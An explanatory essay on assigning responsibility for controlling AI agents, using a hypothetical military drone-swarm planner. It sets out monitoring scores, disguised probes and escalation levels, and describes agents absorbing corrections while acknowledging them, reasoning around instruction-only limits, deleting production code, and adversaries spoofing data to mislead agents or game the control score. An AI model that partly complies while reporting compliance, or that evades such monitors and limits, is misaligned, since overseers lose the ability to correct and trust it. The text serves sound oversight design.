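# Dividing Responsibility for Controlling AI Agents among Developers, Procurement Agencies, Operators, Regulators and International Bodies

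## The five parties and what it takes to control an AI agent

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools. Control of an agent is the ability of authorised people to direct, correct, limit and stop it, and to know what it is doing. Usually no single organisation can do all of this. One firm trains the model, another builds a product around it, a ministry or company buys the product, and the buyer's staff use it under national law and sometimes under norms that states have agreed. Dividing responsibility for control means deciding what each party must do. Armed forces are a good case to study because all of these parties are involved and a mistake can kill people.

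### A planner for surveillance drones

An army might want to watch a contested river crossing with eight surveillance drones but have only one person to run them. It could buy a planner, which is software that takes orders in ordinary English, decides where each drone should fly, sends the flight commands and revises the plan as the camera feeds come in. A copy runs on each drone so that the formation can carry on when the radio link fails. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) traces a hypothetical mission of this kind minute by minute.

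The US military is trying to buy something close to it. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into commands that machines can execute (DIU, 2026). The sample orders in Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) range from "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" to an instruction to hold position, save battery and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". On 19 November the Pentagon announced progress but will not publish results until the challenge ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Researchers had already built prototypes. In *Air-Ground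 Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (Kumar, 2025), a language-model planner directed a drone and a ground robot from seven different plain-language instructions, at up to kilometre scale, and adapted when the instructions changed mid-mission.

The planner begins as a language model that a commercial AI firm trains for general use, perhaps without drones in mind. A defence contractor then connects the model to maps, radios and flight software, writes its standing instructions and decides which tools it can call. Both firms are developers, a word that covers whoever builds the model or the agent around it. The real programme seems to have a similar split. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI partnered with two defence firms that the Pentagon had selected to compete. It cites two people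 familiar with the matter, who said OpenAI's technology would only translate voice commands into digital instructions and would have no part in operating the swarm, weapons integration or targeting authority. A model maker with such a small part in the product can still carry a large part of the control problem, because translation is the step at which "threat" acquires a meaning that a drone can act on.

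The procurement agency specifies, tests, contracts for and accepts the agent on the army's behalf. It sets the acceptance test, which the planner must pass before the agency takes delivery. DIU organised its version of this test as a series of sprints, and a vendor that failed one could not enter the next. Once the army has the planner, its operator is the commander and the staff on watch, who use and supervise it. The national regulator and the international body do not handle the planner themselves. The regulator sets standards and audits the people who do. States use an international body, such as a treaty conference or a United Nations forum, to agree on what any of them may do with such systems.

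| Party | General share | With the drone planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Builds the controls in | Provides a stop command, logs and limits on tools |
| Procurement agency | Specifies the controls and verifies them before purchase | Tests whether the planner obeys corrections |
| Operator | Uses the controls | Sets the limits of the mission, watches, corrects, stops |
| National regulator | Audits and enforces standards | Checks that the agency's test was hard enough |
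| International body | Sets norms between states | Gets states to agree on limits for such planners |

The split follows Sahoo, whose framework for military agents names these five parties and gives each a much finer list of duties.

### What an agent adds to the problem

An older drone flies from one set of coordinates to the next. Its operator can type the wrong coordinates, but the drone has nothing to interpret. Sahoo matches six abilities of AI agents with six ways of losing control of them, and finds that four of the six have no counterpart in older automation.

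Control can fail because the planner misinterprets an order. If it is told to wait unless a threat crosses the line, someone must already have decided whether a fishing boat or a truck with its lights off counts as a threat. The officer who gave the order knew what it meant, but the planner has to infer the meaning from context. An enemy can tamper with that context, for instance by planting a false intelligence report or spoofing a sensor, so that the planner misinterprets a genuine command. Someone therefore has to check before the mission that the software interprets orders as soldiers mean them, which was not necessary for the older drone.

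Correcting a planner is also less straightforward. The older drone turns back when told to, but a planner treats a correction as one more input to a new plan, which may look a lot like the old one. In Sahoo's scenario, an enemy feeds in false sensor data 23 minutes after the start, suggesting a valuable target near the crossing, and three of the eight drones accept it. Five minutes later the commander orders the formation to disregard the target. Two of the three comply, but the third acknowledges the order and moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time away from the target. A screen showing "order received" would have been accurate but would not have shown that this drone had only partly complied. The drone had also collected the most evidence from the false source. This involves another ability of agents, which is to keep a picture of the world and weigh new instructions against it. Sahoo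 made up the numbers to show the mechanism, so they can't be used to estimate how often real planners behave like this.

The planner acts through tools, and the difficulty is that small actions add up. Moving a drone closer, transmitting an assessment and alerting a neighbouring unit are each permitted and minor, but together they may reveal the surveillance or set off a response that nobody can call back. *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026), a working paper based on industry interviews, includes one executive's example of agents deleting a company's entire production code. Another interviewee described the risk as the probability of error multiplied by the number of steps, which is strictly the expected number of errors. With a 1 per cent chance of error per step, 100 steps give one error on average, and a 63 per cent chance of at least one if the steps are independent. The steps in a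 plan generally aren't independent, since later steps build on earlier ones, so an early mistake can spoil much of what follows.

Over a watch of several hours, the operator's knowledge of what the drones are doing becomes outdated, and the radio link drops in and out. A commander may have authority over eight drones and believe that all of them are receiving orders, but control only the five that are. To account for this, the Pentagon's guidance to bidders required the software to show realistically which communications were available and what the drones were doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control", as quoted by Breaking Defense.

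The copies of the planner also work together. If one drone behaves oddly, the others may treat it as compromised and become more resistant to correction, which makes them look odd too, until the whole formation stops responding, even though each drone's reaction can be reasonable on its own. This is probably the most speculative item on Sahoo's list, but it explains why a stop command that works on one drone in a test is weak evidence that it will work on eight.

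*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how far developers of civil agents have got with the most basic controls. It reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025 and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four agents that run autonomously had none, and some business platforms offer only the choice of stopping every agent or withdrawing the whole deployment. Ten agents gave users a detailed trace of their actions, while 12 either offered no monitoring of use or only notified users who reached a usage limit. The researchers ran no tests of their own, so some agents may have undocumented controls, but a buyer relying on the same documents would not learn of them.

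It can be unclear whether a product is an agent. Staufer and colleagues required an agent to have four properties: it works with little oversight, pursues high-level goals through at least three tool calls in a row, can change things outside itself, and copes with vague instructions. The drone planner meets all four, but the waypoint drone does not. CSIS's *Lost in Definition*, a brief from a Washington think tank, found vendors using the word "agent" more loosely, for anything from chat assistants to systems that start actions without being asked. A ministry that orders "agentic capabilities" without specifying what it means may get a chatbot, or something with more autonomy than it realised. The brief recommends that buyers ask what the system may start by itself and what needs a person's approval. These are questions about authority, which are easy to confuse with other questions about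 responsibility.

### Four things called responsibility

People who ask who is responsible for the planner may want to know any of four things.

- A duty is a task that somebody must carry out. A control duty is one specific task that keeps an agent under control, such as testing that it obeys a stop order.
- Authority is the right to decide, for example to accept the planner, launch the drones or change the software.
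- Accountability is the obligation to explain one's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences.
- Liability is the legal obligation to pay for harm or to suffer a penalty.

In a simple case, one person has all four. A driver has to brake, is allowed to decide when to brake, must explain any failure to brake and pays for the damage it causes.

With the planner, duty, authority, accountability and liability can easily fall to different parties. Suppose that one of the drones strays from the crossing and comes down on a farmhouse. An inquiry finds that the AI firm updated its model three weeks earlier, and that the new version interprets "stay near the crossing" more loosely than the old one. The contractor that built the planner had a contractual duty to the army to keep the planner's interpretation of orders within the range the agency had tested, but it had no authority over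 the AI firm's updates. The AI firm had that authority, but no duty to warn the army, with which it had no contract. The commander on watch is accountable and has to explain to superiors, and perhaps to a court, why the drone was where it was, even though the commander did not choose the planner and had no means of testing the model. The ministry may be liable to the farmer even if nobody in it did anything wrong.

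Contracts can shift liability between parties. Norhashim, in *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, a report on a discussion among officials, companies and academics in Singapore, notes that some AI developers offer to cover their customers' losses from copyright claims. Banks negotiate specific terms with developers because they are directly liable when their AI systems fail. Laws on unfair contract terms limit such arrangements. An indemnity from the AI firm would settle who pays for the farmhouse, but not who should have tested the update. Mohanty found no settled legal framework for allocating liability for agents along the chain of firms.

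The planner also has a kind of authority, since it may reroute a drone without asking. But it has no accountability, because no court or superior can make software explain itself and bear the consequences. CSIS therefore treats delegated authority and accountability as separate questions, and spreads responsibility over the designers who set a system's access permissions, the commanders who define its use and the institutions that arrange oversight. This fairly describes how such failures happen, but it also lets each of them blame the others. The worst outcome is a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person or body can properly be held responsible.

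### Civil names, firms in between, and parties that overlap

Civil rules use other words for the same parties. The European Union's AI Act uses "provider" for, roughly, whoever develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name, and "deployer" for whoever uses the system under its own authority. Those terms are close to developer and operator. But Norhashim uses "deployer" for a firm that builds a product on a developer's model and offers it to the public, and "users" for the people who use that product. A deployer in that sense is closer to the contractor that built the drone planner than to an operator. Anyone comparing two documents on who must do what should check how each defines "deployer".

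Firms in the middle, usually called integrators, are the norm. Almost all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, and most come from companies that did not make the model. Some products add another layer. HubSpot, a business software company, sells a tool that lets customers configure their own agents on top of OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues describe the resulting agent as a joint product of the platform and the customer, neither of which fully controls or can see what the other contributed. The drone contractor is in a similar position, because it can neither inspect the model it builds on nor foresee the battlefield conditions its product will face.

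How far up this chain liability should reach depends partly on whether a model is more like a raw material or a component, two comparisons made by participants in Norhashim's roundtable. A raw material's supplier is responsible only for its general quality, while a component's maker is responsible for its design. The component comparison is stronger when the developer made significant design choices and only the developer knows the model's flaws. Both conditions seem to hold for a closed commercial model inside a drone planner.

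One organisation can also be several parties at once. In August 2026 the Pentagon added two commercial models to its own AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), so it distributes models as well as buying them. The Department of War's memorandum *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* makes one Pentagon office the "single joint integrator" for all unmanned and autonomous programmes, so part of the buying side now does work that a contractor would otherwise do.

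The Pentagon's Agent Network project, whose software agents scan intelligence and offer commanders options within seconds, mixes the parties further. The Pentagon's AI office leads it, three military commands are partners, and the project builds on technology from Palantir and a smaller firm, Lumbra, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The announcement promises that commanders will "remain in charge of every decision", which settles who has authority over the decision but not who must check how the agents chose the options.

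Developers and operators sometimes work side by side. Vincent (2026) reported in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that technical experts placed with US Transportation Command prototyped dozens of applications alongside its staff during the 2026 war with Iran. Working this closely helps with control because the people who write the software hear at once when it misreads an order. The weak point is the acceptance test. A ministry that builds, buys and runs its own drone planner still has all the duties of a developer, a procurement agency and an operator, but it has no outside supplier whose work it has a reason to distrust. The builders will be testing their own work unless the ministry gives the test to people who had no part in building the planner.

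## Listing the control duties and naming an owner for each

Outsiders will test the planner only if somebody has listed the test as a separate job and named an owner for it. The usual tool for this is a responsibility matrix, a table with duties as rows and parties as columns. Many organisations fill in the cells with R, A, C and I, which stand for responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. Cranefield and Oren (2026) explain in *Designing for Accountable Agents* that, under this convention, any number of people can be responsible, meaning that they do the work, but only one is accountable, and that person has "yes or no authority" over it. R therefore assigns the duty, while A assigns both authority and accountability.

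The University of Essex's *Responsibility matrix* tells people who run projects to list every task down the side of a table and every role along the top, then fill in the cells. They then check that each task has somebody responsible and exactly one role accountable, and agree the result with the people concerned. This is harder for an AI agent than for a project whose tasks are obvious, because nobody can list the tasks needed to keep control without first knowing how control fails.

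### From six failures to a list of duties

Sahoo builds the list from the six failures that the river-crossing planner illustrates. Each failure has a preventive measure and a number for the commander to watch during the mission, from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control).

| What goes wrong | Preventive measure | Number to watch | Alert below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent misreads an order | Test orders, with and without enemy tampering | Match between intended and actual meaning | 0.7 |
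| A correction barely changes the plan | Test whether corrections change behaviour | Share of the intended change that happened, against a target | 0.6 |
| The agent's own evidence outweighs the operator's word | Confidence reports, source labels, compulsory deference | Gap between the agent's confidence and the operator's | 0.6 |
| Minor actions add up to something nobody can undo | A budget for irreversible actions | Budget left | 0.3 |
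| The operator's knowledge goes out of date | Regular checkpoints | Time since the last one | 0.5 |
| The drones stop responding as a group | Tests with some drones compromised | Share of drones that respond and behave as ordered | 0.7 |

For the test of orders, a panel of military operators writes instructions in the words they would really use and records what each one means. A red team, people who play the enemy, then surrounds the same instructions with false reports and spoofed sensor data. Evaluators rate the distance between the intended and the actual meaning of each order from 0 to 1, and take the average over all N orders:

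interpretation score = 1 − (sum of the distances) ÷ N

An average can be high despite a serious error. A planner that gets 99 of 100 orders exactly right but completely misreads the order to abort still scores 0.99.

The correction test divides the actual change in behaviour by the change the operator intended. A ratio of 1 means the correction worked fully, and a ratio near 0 means the planner cancelled out nearly all of it. To pass, an agent needs a ratio of at least 0.9 on large corrections, such as aborting the mission, and at least 0.6 on moderate ones.

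The measures for beliefs take more work from the commander. The agent labels each assessment with its sources and reports how confident it is, and the commander also gives a confidence level. The index is the largest gap between their confidence levels on any important question. If the agent is 90 per cent sure of a target and the commander is 20 per cent sure, the gap is 0.7. When the commander overrules the agent, the agent has to defer unless that would break a hard-coded safety constraint.

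The irreversibility budget gives every action a score, from 0 for reading a database to 1 for transmitting a weapons release authorisation. The agent keeps a running total and must stop and ask when the total reaches the limit the commander set. The formation also has a joint budget, so that eight drones can't each take a small action when the combined effect would be serious.

At a checkpoint, the agent summarises what it has concluded, done and planned, and the operator confirms or corrects the summary. If a checkpoint is missed, the agent may take only cautious, reversible actions until its understanding and the operator's match again. The group measure is the fraction of drones not lost. With eight drones, losing two gives 0.75 and no alert, but losing three gives 0.625 and triggers one.

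### One score and five levels of response

Prevention will sometimes fail, so the framework adds measures for detecting a loss of control and for correcting it. The main detective measure is the Control Quality Score, which is simply the lowest of the six numbers at any moment:

CQS = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

Taking the minimum means that one bad number still shows when the other five are perfect. The commander also sends probes, small and harmless corrections such as turning a secondary sensor slightly, to see whether the agent still responds. The probes have to look like ordinary orders, or an agent could comply with them and resist the corrections that matter.

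The score then sets how much freedom the agent has.

| Score | Level | What the agent may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0.8 | Normal operations | Continue the mission |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated monitoring | Continue, with more checkpoints and probes |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted autonomy | Take reversible actions only; its budget freezes |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal autonomy | Hold position and protect itself; ask before each action |
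| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Return to base, hold position or power down |

Software outside the agent has to enforce these limits by taking tools away, because a planner might reason its way around a rule given only as an instruction. The other corrective measures are resetting contaminated beliefs, removing unresponsive drones from the formation, and a mandatory review of any incident in which the score fell below 0.6. A partial reset returns only the disputed assessments to neutral and rebuilds them from sources the operator approves. A full reset discards the whole picture, which is a serious loss during a mission.

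Taking the minimum can restrict the planner well before it reaches a limit the commander set. Suppose the commander grants a budget of 10 points. Once the planner has spent 4, the budget measure stands at 0.6, and any further spending pushes the whole score into restricted autonomy and freezes the budget. The alert for the budget itself comes only after 7 points. The planner can therefore spend only about 4 of its 10 points unless somebody tops up the budget. Similarly, if the longest acceptable gap between checkpoints is 30 minutes, a planner with nothing wrong with it loses some of its freedom soon after minute 12. Sahoo says that the six numbers still need calibrating against real data, and those for the budget and checkpoints look like good places to start.

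An enemy could also attack the score itself by feeding in odd data or making a healthy drone look compromised. This could push the formation into a lower level and take it out of action without touching a drone. Sahoo calls this denial-of-governance and proposes keeping the exact thresholds secret, varying them at random within approved ranges, and including such attacks in the tests before delivery.

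### The matrix

Sahoo sets out who does what in a matrix of eight tables, one for each of the six preventive measures, one for detection and one for correction.

| Control duty | Developer | Procurement agency | Operator | National regulator | International body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpreting orders | Log how the agent read each order | Design and run the test, set the pass mark | – | Audit the test | – |
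| Obeying corrections | Monitor behaviour, prevent absorption | Run the test, set the thresholds | Watch the ratio, report absorption | – | – |
| Deferring on beliefs | Build confidence reports, source labels and deference | Test with false information | Overrule the agent, report contamination | Set standards | – |
| Limiting irreversible actions | Classify actions, keep the total | Check the classes and that nothing bypasses the limit | Set and top up the budget | Set minimum standards | – |
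| Keeping the operator up to date | Build the summaries | Check that people can understand them | Attend checkpoints, set how often | Set minimum standards | – |
| Controlling the group | Build coordination that resists cascades | Compromise some drones in a test | Manage lost drones, set the joint budget | Set standards, require group tests | – |
| Monitoring live | Build the instruments, disguise the probes | Check the numbers and the display | Watch, respond, send probes | – | – |
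| Responding and recovering | Enforce the limits, support resets | – | Carry out the response, start the review | Run or oversee the review, enforce findings | Receive anonymised findings |
| **Cells filled** | **8 of 8** | **7** | **7** | **6** | **1** |

Of the 40 cells, 29 have an entry. The developer has a job in every row, and almost every row has somebody to check the developer's work. The number of entries doesn't measure workload, since most cells hold more than one job and "attend checkpoints" can take up a whole watch.

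Some of the empty cells are harmless, because a treaty conference, for example, can't test a planner. (Outside the tables, Sahoo gives international work a larger role, with common scores, minimum levels for conventional operations and a ban on autonomous agents in nuclear decisions.) But the operator's empty cell in the top row is misleading, because the test depends on military operators to write the orders and record what they mean. An agency that worked from the table alone might leave the operators out and test the planner on its own staff's idea of an order.

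The procurement agency's one gap looks more serious. In the last row, the developer must ensure that the planner can't get around the restrictions, but no party is assigned to verify this before delivery. The agency checks the budget limit and the display, and it should also check the safe state and the belief reset. It also needs the developer's help with resets years after delivery, which the developer has little reason to give unless the contract requires it.

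The regulator has no entry under obeying corrections or monitoring live. Leaving it out of live missions is defensible, because commanders don't want a civilian auditor in the chain of command and many missions are secret. But an agent can pass every test and go wrong later, and a regulator that only audits tests will hear of it only if someone reports it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds the same weakness in the EU's AI Act, which relies largely on firms' reports before a product reaches the market and periodic updates afterwards. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says human reviewers need real-time access to logs, and possibly the authority to suspend a system. It adds that such oversight is only realistic with automation, and notes that the Mills Review has recommended an AI-enabled model of supervision to the UK's financial regulator.

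A regulator can watch operations without running them, as the NRC does at US nuclear plants. It has stationed inspectors there since the late 1970s, at least two per plant. They visit control rooms, read the operators' logbooks and watch the staff work every day. Because a drone formation moves, the closest equivalent for the planner would probably be to send the regulator the full record of scores and alerts after each mission.

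### What the commander sees at minute 28

The eight-drone mission at the river crossing shows how much can depend on one cell. The mission is weak evidence about drones because it is an illustration, not an experiment. It is still a fair test of Sahoo's formulas, which should at least give consistent results on Sahoo's own example.

Corrections enter the Control Quality Score through this formula:

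n₂ = min(correction ratio ÷ target, 1)

At the start of the mission, the correction ratio is 0.92 and Sahoo scores it as 0.92, which implies a target of 1.0. At minute 28, the third of the deceived drones only partly obeys the order to disregard the false target, which gives a ratio of 0.4. Sahoo scores this as 0.67, which implies a target of 0.6.

| Target | Score at the start (ratio 0.92) | Score at minute 28 (ratio 0.4) | Alert at minute 28? |
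| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 throughout | 0.92 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 0.6 throughout | 1.00 | 0.67 | No |
| As in the scenario | 0.92 | 0.67 | No |

No single target produces both of Sahoo's scores, and the choice of target changes which controls apply. The alert for corrections goes off below 0.6, so a score of 0.67 does not trigger it. If nothing else is wrong, the formation goes into elevated monitoring and the third drone keeps all its tools. With a target of 1.0, the overall score could be no higher than 0.40, whatever the other five numbers were. The formation would then go into restricted autonomy at the least, its budget would freeze, and a review would be compulsory afterwards.

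The 0.6 probably comes from the test before delivery, where it is the pass mark for moderate corrections. A drone with a ratio of 0.4 would fail that test, yet in flight it wouldn't set off an alert until its ratio fell below 0.36, which is 60 per cent of 0.6. Sahoo argues for live measurement mainly because an agent might score 0.95 in testing and 0.4 after hours of bad data, and nobody would notice the drop without it. But with a target of 0.6, a drop to 0.4 wouldn't set off an alert, so the commander might miss it even with live measurement.

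A target below 1.0 is sometimes acceptable. If the order is to search a little further north, going most of the way may be good enough, and a crew that gets an alert for every small shortfall will learn to dismiss the alerts. But if the order is to disregard a decoy, a drone that still spends most of its sensor time on the decoy has not complied, so 1.0 seems right.

The procurement agency sets the thresholds for corrections, perhaps years before the mission, and the score the commander sees depends on them. The regulator has no entry in this row or in one other, so no outside party has to check the agency's choice. An easy fix would be to show the commander the raw ratio and the target next to the score. It would also be sensible to fill the regulator's empty cell with the job of checking the target. None of the eight tables names an owner for another setting, the size of the gap between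 the agent's confidence and the operator's that counts as a total loss of control on that measure.

### A civil matrix with finer columns

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards organisation OASIS Open, has published a matrix for companies that buy and use AI. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) divides an AI system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model. The matrix has a column for each of five parties: the model provider, the cloud or platform provider, the "agentic provider" that supplies the software for running agents, the application developer, and the organisation that uses the result. The first four are suppliers, and Sahoo's matrix would put most of them in a single developer column. CoSAI's matrix has no column for regulators or international bodies.

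CoSAI's finer columns are an improvement for the drone planner. When a cell is marked only "developer", the AI firm and the contractor can't tell which of them has to act, and in the farmhouse accident it was unclear which of them was responsible. However, Sahoo's matrix separates buying from using, while CoSAI combines them. An army needs that distinction because the people who accept the planner aren't the people who will be on watch with it.

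CoSAI also says there should be "exactly one accountable party per activity", a rule that Sahoo's tables lack. Its example is an attacker who uses a malicious prompt to get personal data out of a company's chatbot.

- The model provider is accountable for the model's weakness to such prompts and for documenting it.
- The platform provider is accountable for isolating customers from one another.
- The application developer is accountable for the controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
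- The company is accountable for having classified the data and decided what the chatbot could reach.

With this division, the argument is about which control failed and who repairs it. Otherwise each of the four can blame the next.

All 17 rows in CoSAI's detailed matrices have one accountable party. In five of them no party is marked responsible (R), so presumably the accountable party also does the work. But CoSAI's list of evidence departs from the rule by naming two accountable parties for three of the five layers. CoSAI also grades agents by autonomy from L0 to L5. Agents at L4 and L5 most need a single accountable party, but the agentic provider and the application developer share accountability for how these agents behave. At L4, people handle only the exceptions, which fairly describes one officer with eight drones.

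Any matrix would benefit from two other parts of the framework. It requires evidence for every assignment, such as a kill switch test every month or after each deployment for agents at L4 and L5. It also sets five tiers of human intervention, each with a response time and a named role. For example, an incident commander has ten seconds to order a halt after a safety violation. Sahoo's levels take effect automatically based on a measured score, while CoSAI's tiers depend on a person. An army would want both in case the score is wrong or the person responds too slowly.

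CoSAI leaves consequences to law and contracts. An "accountable" party in its matrix is therefore not yet fully accountable, because the matrix creates no body that can judge and penalise that party.

### One accountable owner for each duty

Sahoo's framework assigns accountability after an incident, once a review has worked out the causes, whereas the rule of one owner assigns it beforehand. If three parties have entries in a row and none is marked A (accountable), each can assume that another will notice when the work isn't done.

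Experiments on shared monitoring give this worry some support. People who know that someone else is checking do not work independently, which reduces the benefit of a second inspector. If one inspector catches 70 per cent of faults, two who work independently should catch 91 per cent, because both miss a fault only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of the time. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews two aviation studies in which pairs noticed no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In simulations of a chemical plant, people checked the automation less when they had a partner, and in one of these studies the pair together checked no more than one person alone.

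Checking one after the other works better. In Cymek's own experiments, about 20 people searched images alone for rare targets and 40 searched in pairs, taking turns. Second inspectors who could see their partner's marks spent less time searching, while those who couldn't showed no sign of slacking. Both kinds of pair still found more targets than people working alone. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system with a growing number of guards. The results supported two of the three ways the political scientist Scott Sagan had argued extra guards can reduce security.

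This evidence comes from individuals in laboratories or from a model, and ministries may behave differently. Still, it suggests that the regulator should examine the planner before reading the agency's test results. It also suggests caution about seating a regulator next to the commander at a live display, the arrangement with the poorest record.

The main objection to the rule is that a single A oversimplifies, since harm from an agent usually has several causes spread over several parties. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes giving each party a number between 0 and 1 for its responsibility for a particular harm, with separate numbers for separate dimensions of responsibility. For the farmhouse, the AI firm, the contractor, the agency and the commander would each get some share. A more practical objection is that a party without an A may stop caring. The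 GAO's *Government Performance Management*, a guide from the US Congress's audit office, finds that a single leader centralises accountability and speeds up decisions, but that agencies which share leadership get more commitment from those involved.

Cranefield and Oren distinguish forward-looking responsibility, the obligation to do a task, from backward-looking responsibility, the causal link to a failure. Most of the objection concerns the second kind. Graded shares are useful for investigating a harm, but much less useful for assigning work beforehand, because someone with a 0.3 share of the duty to run a test can't tell from that share whether they have to run it. People can still share the work when each duty has one owner. The matrix in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) lets three roles trigger an agent's emergency stop, but only one of them is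 accountable for it. That seems right, because a stop command should be easy to reach and have an owner who makes sure it works.

The same matrix makes a deliberate exception for putting a new agent policy into effect, which requires two signatures and makes both signatories accountable. Splitting that row in two mostly removes the exception, with one row for deciding that the policy is right and another for confirming that it passed its checks. When two people each have a yes-or-no decision to make, there are usually two separate duties.

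The FCA's *SYSC 24.3 Who prescribed responsibilities should be allocated to*, guidance for UK financial firms on the duties of senior managers, expects that two managers will not normally hold a responsibility jointly, but accepts exceptions such as job shares and handovers. A firm may split a responsibility if it can justify doing so, but each part must go to one manager "without any gaps", and in general no more than two managers should be involved. NHS Education for Scotland's *RACI matrix* also says that each task should "normally" have one accountable person. The most defensible rule is probably that each duty has one owner and that somebody must justify any exception.

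The farmhouse accident shows how to split "managing model updates", which is too broad for one owner, into narrower duties. The AI firm tells the contractor before it changes the model. The contractor passes the notice on and holds back the new version. The procurement agency repeats the test of orders. The commander flies only a version that has passed. Each duty has one natural owner, and an inquiry could quickly find out which duty was not met.

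It also shows where the rule stops working. The FCA expects the owner of a responsibility to have enough seniority, resources and authority to carry it out. A bank's chief executive can arrange that, but no chief executive has authority over an AI firm, a defence contractor and an army together. The contractor in the farmhouse case had no power over the AI firm's updates, so putting an A in its cell would have named someone to blame without making the accident any less likely.

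## Deciding which party should carry a duty

To avoid giving a duty to a party that can't perform it, a ministry can ask five questions about each duty.

- Who can prevent the harm most cheaply? If the planner keeps misreading "hold", the AI firm can correct the model once. Otherwise every army that uses it has to train its staff to avoid the word.
- Who has the information? The AI firm knows that it changed the model last week. The commander knows that fishing boats use the crossing at dawn.
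- Who has the authority to act in time? A regulator may have the power to ban the planner, but a ban could take months and a drone can do harm in minutes.
- Who can pay? A small contractor that goes bankrupt after an accident leaves the victims with nothing.
- Who is independent enough to judge? A firm that earns money when the planner passes a test shouldn't decide whether it passed.

The question about cost comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have avoided an accident at the lowest cost, should bear the cost of the accident.

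Some of these tests matter more than others. A party without the authority to act in time can't perform the duty, so authority is close to a requirement. Independence is essential for judging somebody else's work but matters little for most other duties. A lack of information is easier to fix, because a contract can require one party to tell another what it knows. A lack of money is easier still to fix, since an insurer or the state can pay on the party's behalf. Cost is then a good way to choose among the remaining parties.

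### Two duties on which the tests disagree

In the farmhouse case, the procurement agency was given the job of retesting the planner after a model update. The tests for assigning a duty give different results on whether that was the right choice, and on who should stop using the new version if a flaw turns up later.

| Test | Retesting the planner after an update | Stopping use of a flawed version |
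| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheapest | Contractor, which already has the simulator | AI firm, which can withdraw a version for all its customers |
| Best informed | AI firm, which knows what changed | AI firm, which sees failures at other customers |
| Authority in time | Procurement agency, which can refuse the version | Commander, who can recall the drones at once |
| Able to pay | AI firm or ministry | AI firm or ministry |
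| Independent | Procurement agency or outside testers | Hardly matters |

The contractor could run the retest at the lowest cost and the AI firm has the best information for it, but both would lose money if the planner failed the retest, so the procurement agency should remain responsible for it. The agency can still get most of the savings by borrowing the contractor's simulator and requiring a list of changes from the AI firm.

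The duty to stop a flawed version is harder to assign. The AI firm will probably learn of the flaw first, and for a civil product it might simply switch the version off. But it doesn't know that eight drones are over a contested river, where losing the planner could be more dangerous than the flaw. It may also be unable to reach the copies on the drones. The commander should therefore decide whether to stop using the version, and the AI firm should have a separate duty to warn the army within a fixed number of hours. Because a commander in the middle of an important mission may be tempted to keep flying, the agency could list beforehand the kinds of flaw that ground the planner automatically.

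### How the bill changes what people do

Whether a party performs its duty depends partly on who pays when something goes wrong. A hypothetical example illustrates how much this can matter.

Suppose an accident with an agent would cost 100 and has a 10 per cent chance of happening, so the expected loss is 10. The developer could spend 4 on a fix that lowers the chance by 6 percentage points, saving 6 on average. The operator could spend 2 on monitoring that lowers it by another 3 points, saving 3 on average. Both precautions are worth taking, and together they reduce the chance of an accident to 1 per cent.

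Suppose that the developer, the procurement agency and the operator agree to split any loss equally. The developer would spend 4 on the fix but get back only 2, a third of the 6 it saves. The operator would spend 2 and get back 1. Neither would act, so the expected cost would stay at 10.

| Who pays for an accident | Fix? | Monitoring? | Cost of precautions | Expected loss | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
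| Three parties, in equal shares | No | No | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Operator alone | No | Yes | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Developer alone | Yes | No | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Whoever breached a defined duty, in full | Yes | Yes | 6 | 1 | 7 |

Under the last rule, the developer has a duty to make the fix and the operator has a duty to monitor. If the accident happens, a party that neglected its duty pays the full 100 and a party that did its duty pays nothing. If the operator is monitoring, a developer that skips the fix has a 7 per cent chance of paying 100. Its expected bill is 7, so it would rather spend 4 on the fix. Once the fix is in place, an operator that skips monitoring faces an expected bill of 4, so it would rather spend 2 on monitoring.

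Changing the shares wouldn't achieve this. The developer makes the fix only if it bears more than two-thirds of the loss (4 ÷ 6), and the operator monitors only if it bears more than two-thirds (2 ÷ 3), so their shares would have to add up to more than the whole loss. The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). When team members divide all of a joint result among themselves and nobody can observe individual effort, no division gets all of them to make the right effort. Defined duties avoid the problem because an inquiry can find out who did what, and each party's payment then depends on its own conduct.

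That only works if the inquiry has good evidence. If it could prove only half of all breaches, the developer's expected bill for skipping the fix would fall from 7 to 3.5, and skipping it would be cheaper than making it. This is a strong reason to insist on the logs and version records that the responsibility matrix requires.

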